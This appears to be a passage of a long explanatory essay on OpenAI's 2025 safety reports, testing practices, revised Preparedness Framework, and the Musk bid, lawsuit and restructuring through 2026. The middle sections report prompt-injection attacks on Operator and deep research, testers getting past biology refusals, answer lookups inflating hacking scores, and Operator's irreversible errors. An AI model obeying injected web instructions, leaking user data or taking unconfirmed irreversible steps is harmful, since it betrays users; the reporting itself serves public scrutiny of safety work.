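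Operator was rated Low on autonomy partly because it tended to read long strings of characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and got them wrong. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The rating could change quickly once someone fixed the interface.

### Reading the hacking scores

Deep research's cybersecurity rating came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used more than 100 published exercises and counted one as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. Deep research solved 70% of the professional-level exercises with web access and 47% without it.

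Most of the large apparent gain in hacking ability from browsing came from looking up answers, which wouldn't help against a system that nobody has published a solution for. People had posted solutions to many of these exercises online, and OpenAI found many runs in which the model had come across crucial steps or the whole answer. It removed those runs and recalculated the success rate on single tries, since some exercises no longer had 12 valid runs. The professional-level score fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and the college-level score from 56.8% to 39%. The new scores were within the margin of error of the results without web access.

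Much of the gap between the 70% and the 17.7% comes from allowing 12 tries instead of one, rather than from looking up answers. If every exercise were equally hard, a model with a 17.7% chance on each try would solve about 90% of them within 12 tries. Deep research solved only 47% without the web, so its successes must have clustered on the easier exercises. The 12-try score is more useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can fail repeatedly without consequences, and the single-try score is more useful for one whom the first failure would expose.

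The Medium rating doesn't depend on the tainted runs, because the model also reached that threshold without web access. OpenAI said the model fell short of High even with the tainted runs counted. The company also cautioned that the exercises are much simpler than real attacks, in which hackers must chain several weaknesses together and evade defenders without knowing whether a way in exists.

### The biology warning

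The biology results were more worrying. OpenAI rated deep research Medium on CBRN because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also warned that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create such threats. That ability would earn a High rating, which OpenAI expected its models to reach "in the near future".

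The test results were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the research version without safety training scored 62%, and all the models tested beat the average human baseline. On open-ended questions about fixing laboratory procedures, the released version scored 28%, below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with doctorates.

The released version also reliably refused a set of detailed questions about biological threats that the research version answered. But outside testers got past some of the model's refusals in the areas they tried, which included dangerous advice. As the underlying models improved, protection had to depend more on safeguards such as refusals and less on gaps in the models' knowledge.

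### Prompt injection and mistakes

Operator and deep research were also vulnerable to prompt injection, because they read web pages that strangers control. An attacker hides instructions in a page, and the model may follow them instead of the user's. It could then give a wrong answer or leak the user's private data.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 attack scenarios to which older versions had been susceptible. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no protection and in 23% with the final safeguards. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered only one truly concerning. A separate monitor, which pauses Operator when it suspects an attack, caught that one. The monitor detected 99% of 77 attempts collected from testing sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI had raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in one day, after a session turned up new attacks.

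OpenAI reported that attacks succeeded much less often against deep research than against Operator, but the rates aren't comparable because OpenAI chose Operator's test scenarios from ones that had already fooled that system. Before OpenAI added safeguards to deep research, text attacks worked 1.5% to 4% of the time and attacks involving images 5% to 19%. Afterwards, two of more than 1,100 attempts succeeded, one of each type. OpenAI also stopped the model from visiting web addresses it had made up, which makes it harder to leak data even after an attack succeeds. OpenAI expected some real attacks on deep research to be more advanced than those in its tests.

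Operator could also do harm without an attacker. In 100 ordinary tasks, a version without safeguards made 13 errors. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user before taking steps like these. It asked in 92% of the cases that called for it, and OpenAI estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%.

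### Disputes over release practice

OpenAI gave deep research to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, 23 days before it published the tool's system card. The card came out on February 25, the day OpenAI began extending the tool to $20-a-month Plus subscribers, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted. A Change.org petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked whether OpenAI assumed that Pro users posed no risks.

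OpenAI wrote in the card that it had completed its safety tests and reviews before the first release and did more testing before the wider one. This may be true, but outsiders couldn't check the tests while people were already using the product. The biology warning also mattered to people who would never subscribe.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had only seven days to test an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a version saved before training was complete. OpenAI shared some of its internal results to help METR interpret its findings. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take people about 30 minutes. It placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, in line with OpenAI's results. GPT-4.5's system card acknowledges that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model.

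METR's access has improved since. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final model, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without the usual guardrails (METR, 2026). But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

People also disagreed over whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of AI capability. The original card said that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", but OpenAI deleted the line within hours, "for reasons unclear", according to Kahn. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* argues that it plainly was one, because it was the biggest model the public had ever been able to try. OpenAI's original wording had some basis, since GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the Preparedness tests.

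The "frontier model" label matters because OpenAI's duties under its own policies can depend on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

### The March essay

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, an essay published in early March, OpenAI says that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and now sees it as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. If progress is gradual, OpenAI argues, the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it, which it calls iterative deployment. It gives GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of its older, more cautious approach.

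Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected on X. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment. He said none of this rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He praised most of the essay but thought this passage treated concerns as alarmist, so that the company would "just keep shipping" unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

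Brundage seems right about the history. OpenAI released a partial version of GPT-2 first and the full model months later, when no serious misuse had appeared. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, which it could not have undone. He supported iterative deployment for current models, as long as a company also uses it to work out when to stop.

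Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when each release differs only slightly from the last. That is a problem for OpenAI's argument, because deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on college-level hacking exercises, even without web access. However, OpenAI says in the essay that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict access to trusted users or release only things made with the model.

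### Less time for testing

On April 11 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless". A former technical employee criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints rather than the models it released.

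The Decoder reported that OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The system cards partly support both sides. OpenAI ran most of o3-mini's tests on the released version and used a near-final one only for attacks by human testers and two persuasion studies. For GPT-4.5, it reused difficult prompts from earlier models instead of running new attacks by human testers. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers to these prompts only about half the time. Reusing prompts saves time and makes models easier to compare, but human testers can find problems that nobody has yet written a test for, such as the gaps in Operator's monitor that the earlier session exposed.

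### The April 2025 framework

OpenAI published a new version of the framework on April 15, shortly after the newsletter Obsolete contacted it for comment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with most of what the old framework called autonomy, to a list for further research. It also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, saying they played no practical part in its decisions. A model rated High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must stop development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

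The new rules made the system simpler but gave the public less early warning. None of the four systems would have crossed a threshold under them, so outsiders would not have learned from a rating that deep research was more capable at hacking than earlier models.

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, although it was the only category in which all four systems had rated Medium. It now tracks only capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI argued that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that it could deal with the problem through usage rules, such as its ban on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Propaganda does usually work slowly, but usage rules don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a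 model back.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another clause, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

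A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's models prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But being safer than a rival with almost no safeguards is a low bar, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has increased. The clause also builds into OpenAI's safety policy some of the competitive pressure that Adler warned about in January.

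### What happened to the four systems

OpenAI first used the new framework for o3 and o4-mini, which it released the day after the framework. In May, it replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025). In July, it combined the abilities of Operator and deep research in a new product, ChatGPT agent, and in August it retired Operator.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks, less than five months after warning that its models were close to that level. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

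OpenAI was unsure from the start whether it would keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers because the model was so expensive, and it stopped in July 2025. It later removed the model from the menu on ChatGPT's website, according to an item listed in gwern.net's *‘GPT-4.5’ directory*. By March 2026, OpenAI was also applying its High safeguards for cybersecurity, about a year after deep research became its first model rated Medium in that category.

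## Musk's bid, the SoftBank round and control of OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board could overrule the company's managers on any of these releases, but the restructuring plan of December 2024 would have ended that arrangement. The nonprofit could not simply hand over control, because under American law a charity is expected to get fair value for what it gives up. OpenAI intended to pay it in shares. More shares for the nonprofit would leave fewer for investors, but if it got too few, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object. The price also mattered to the court hearing Musk's lawsuit. In February Musk made his own offer for control, and in March SoftBank agreed to invest on terms that made the old structure expensive to keep.

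### Musk's offer

On February 10, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion in cash, which the press rounded to $97.4 billion. The bidders included Musk's company xAI, which might have merged with OpenAI afterwards, according to *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI* (Clark and Metz, 2025). The others were the investment firms Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, Vy Capital and 8VC, and the Hollywood agent Ari Emanuel, through his fund.

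The offer was a four-page letter of intent with a deadline of May 10. Mathews (2025) reported in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI* that the bidders asked to see OpenAI's facilities, books and records. They wanted to buy the charity's assets, the most valuable of which were its control of the company and its right to any profits above the investors' caps. Microsoft and the other investors would presumably have kept their stakes, so $97.4 billion was not a price for the whole of OpenAI.

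Altman replied "No thank you" on X the same day and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the bid. Two days later, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion to a for-profit. Otherwise, they wrote, the charity must get "what an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets" (quoted in Malay Mail, 2025).

The board unanimously rejected the bid on February 14. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition", and the board told Toberoff in a letter that the offer was "not in the best interests" of OpenAI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI board rejects Elon Musk’s takeover bid* (2025). Taylor added that any reorganization would strengthen the nonprofit. The board's lawyer, Andrew Nussbaum, had said earlier that week that the directors' only fiduciary duty was to the mission and that a competitor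 could not decide what served that mission.

Musk's lawyers had a reasonable point about price. The people who ran OpenAI were arranging for the company to buy out a charity they also ran, so they had a reason to pay too little. A cash offer from outside gave regulators a figure to compare with theirs. Ghaffary and Metz (2025) wrote in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* that Musk may have raised the minimum OpenAI would have to pay. They quoted Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who thought the board was entitled to refuse the bid but could not ignore what it meant for the value of the charity's assets.

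Altman called the bid a tactic to "slow us down", and there is a lot to support this too. Musk owned a competitor, which would have seen OpenAI's records. He offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI did what he was already demanding in court. Even a refused offer could help him by raising the price of the charity, which would dilute OpenAI's investors while the company was negotiating with SoftBank. OpenAI countersued in April and called the bid a sham.

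Both readings can be right. Musk's motives don't reduce the value of the charity's assets, but they make his bid weaker evidence of that value, because a bidder who expects a refusal can offer almost any amount. The board also had good grounds to reject a high bid that it thought would harm the mission. But if the charity's control was too important to sell to Musk for cash, OpenAI had to explain why its own plan had the charity give up that control for shares.

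### The March ruling

Musk had also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the conversion until a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4. *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) also denies three other requests. In one, Musk's side alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors, and relied mainly on newspaper articles, which the judge called hearsay.

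The claim about the conversion was much closer. It depended on whether Musk's donations, which Gonzalez Rogers put at more than $44 million, had created a charitable trust, which would legally require OpenAI to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. The two sides had no contract or gift agreement, only emails. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI until it firmly committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had also considered turning it into a for-profit. She called the question a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

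She was more sympathetic on the consequences. She wrote that protecting a trust, if one existed, would be in the public interest, and that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a for-profit does irreparable harm. She offered to hold a trial on this claim as early as the fall of 2025.

OpenAI had asked the judge to consider Musk's bid as evidence, arguing that he could hardly object to a transfer of the charity's assets while trying to buy them. Musk's lawyers called the bid irrelevant. The judge said she did not need it to reach her decision, but noted that it "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". The bid may have weakened Musk's position in court while helping the charity argue for a better price.

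Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, thought the ruling left OpenAI's plan in some danger. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), he took it to mean that there might well be a charitable trust and a serious flaw in the plan, but that the court needed more evidence. Local News Matters pointed out that the value of the charity's assets was still unknown.

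### The $40 billion round

On March 31, OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced $40 billion of new investment at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. The investors therefore valued OpenAI at $260 billion before their money went in, and together they would get about 13% of it. The deal was the largest private funding round on record, according to the research firm PitchBook.

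SoftBank committed the whole $40 billion but planned to pass on, or syndicate, $10 billion of it to other investors, including Microsoft and the investment firms Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive. According to a person familiar with the deal cited in Ghaffary (2025), *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, SoftBank would provide $7.5 billion and the others $2.5 billion in April, followed by $22.5 billion from SoftBank and $7.5 billion from the others by the end of the year.

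The size of the December payment depended on the restructuring. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives these terms:

| | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| SoftBank's total commitment | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, to change its structure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose $20 billion of SoftBank's commitment. The loss might have been closer to $10 billion, because the terms allowed other investors to add up to $10 billion to SoftBank's reduced December payment. But OpenAI would have had to find those investors after failing to restructure as promised. Even a $10 billion loss would have exceeded the $6.6 billion it raised in its previous round.

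Finding replacements might have been hard. Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts* quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who thought SoftBank might be almost the only investor still willing to back plans this large, and that even SoftBank might not have the capital. SoftBank planned to borrow the first $10 billion.

Reuters described the condition as OpenAI "transitioning to for-profit", but SoftBank's published terms were narrower. They required OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning the rules that set who is paid from profits and in what order, and that cap investors' returns. SoftBank wanted ordinary shares without caps. The terms did not require the charity to give up control, although OpenAI was planning to make that change at the same time as the recapitalization.

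### Comparing the prices

Musk's $97.4 billion bid was equal to 62% of the $157 billion valuation that investors agreed to in October 2024, and 37% of the $260 billion pre-money valuation that SoftBank accepted. To match his offer in shares, OpenAI would have had to give the charity roughly the same percentage of the company, depending on which valuation was used.

But the figures measure different things. The investors were pricing a share of future profits, and a 13% stake wouldn't give them control of the company. Musk was bidding for control, which buyers usually pay extra for, and for the charity's claim to profits above the caps. That claim is very hard to value because it might be worth little if OpenAI became a large but ordinary technology company, but could give the charity most of the money if OpenAI built AGI and earned many trillions of dollars. So the more seriously people took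 OpenAI's ambitions, the more highly they should have valued the charity's rights.

### The safety objection

Many critics considered the price secondary. Encode, a youth-led AI policy campaign group, argued in a December 2024 brief in Musk's case that the board would no longer be able to cancel investors' equity if safety required it.

Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Steven Adler, filed their own brief in April 2025. They said that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit staff who cared about safety, and that removing that control would violate the mission. They expected a for-profit OpenAI to have more reason to cut corners on safety. They also expected it to have less reason to keep its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

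Later that month former employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others sent an open letter called *Not For Private Gain* to the two attorneys general. They argued that no payment could make up for the loss of control, because grants for health care or education would not give the charity a say in how OpenAI built AGI.

Under the SoftBank deadline, if the directors had come to think in the fall of 2025 that the new structure was unsafe, they could still have refused it, but the company would have lost up to $20 billion that it needed for computing power. The old structure was meant to let a board make such decisions without putting investors first. The October 2024 investors had reportedly won a similar term, the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

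OpenAI answered that its mission required the money. In December 2024 it wrote that it had to raise more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also said the plan would create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history. The argument has some merit, because a charity that controls a lab too poor to train leading models has little influence over how AGI turns out. But it is a much stronger case for removing the profit caps than for removing nonprofit control, especially as SoftBank's published condition covered only financial terms.

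The critics may also have overrated the charity's control over the company. The board fired Altman in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't use it without risking the company. More money from investors would probably make that power even harder to use, whatever the legal structure, because the company would have more to lose.

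### Keeping nonprofit control

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. It said it made the decision after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The company would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit caps, but the charity would control it and own a large stake. SoftBank kept its commitment, which fits the narrow wording of its condition.

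OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The foundation thus kept control and received shares worth more than the cash Musk had offered. They were worth more because OpenAI's valuation had risen to about $500 billion. At the March valuation of $300 billion, the same 26% would have been worth $78 billion, well short of Musk's bid. It's unclear whether the bid made OpenAI more generous, but the foundation didn't get the 37% that would have matched his price in the spring.

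In exchange, the foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. That was probably a good trade if OpenAI does only fairly well, but if it makes the enormous profits the caps were designed for, most of the money will now go to shareholders.

The attorneys general attached conditions on safety. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release. On paper, these powers give the former employees much of what they had asked for. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so a director who wanted to stop a release on the charity's behalf would often be overruling a business they also directed.

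SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on December 26, 2025. Other investors had put in $11 billion, which brought the round to $41 billion, and SoftBank's stake reached about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Because the March agreement had fixed the price, SoftBank was buying at little more than half of OpenAI's valuation at the time. It would have had little reason to cut its payment even if OpenAI had missed the deadline, but OpenAI's board could not have known that when it agreed to the terms in March.

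### The verdict

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI had already restructured. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had donated without conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

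On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He filed the complaint in August 2024, and the time limit was three years, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI had argued that any harm occurred before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises.

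The jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether Altman had broken it, so the question that Gonzalez Rogers called a toss-up in 2025 is still open. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overrule a jury on a question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the timing was such a question and that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

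### Money in late 2026

The restructuring made it easier for OpenAI to raise money, and it has needed a lot more. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank was to pay in three installments, and it borrowed all of the $10 billion it paid in July, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). As new investors came in, the foundation's stake fell to about 22.5%.

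At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to reports summarized by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year, more than it had planned, and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the amount and its target valuation. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion.

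A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the current rate if all of it were available to spend. OpenAI said that its revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. It plans to go public in 2027. The foundation's directors may then have to decide whether to hold back a model while public shareholders watch the share price.
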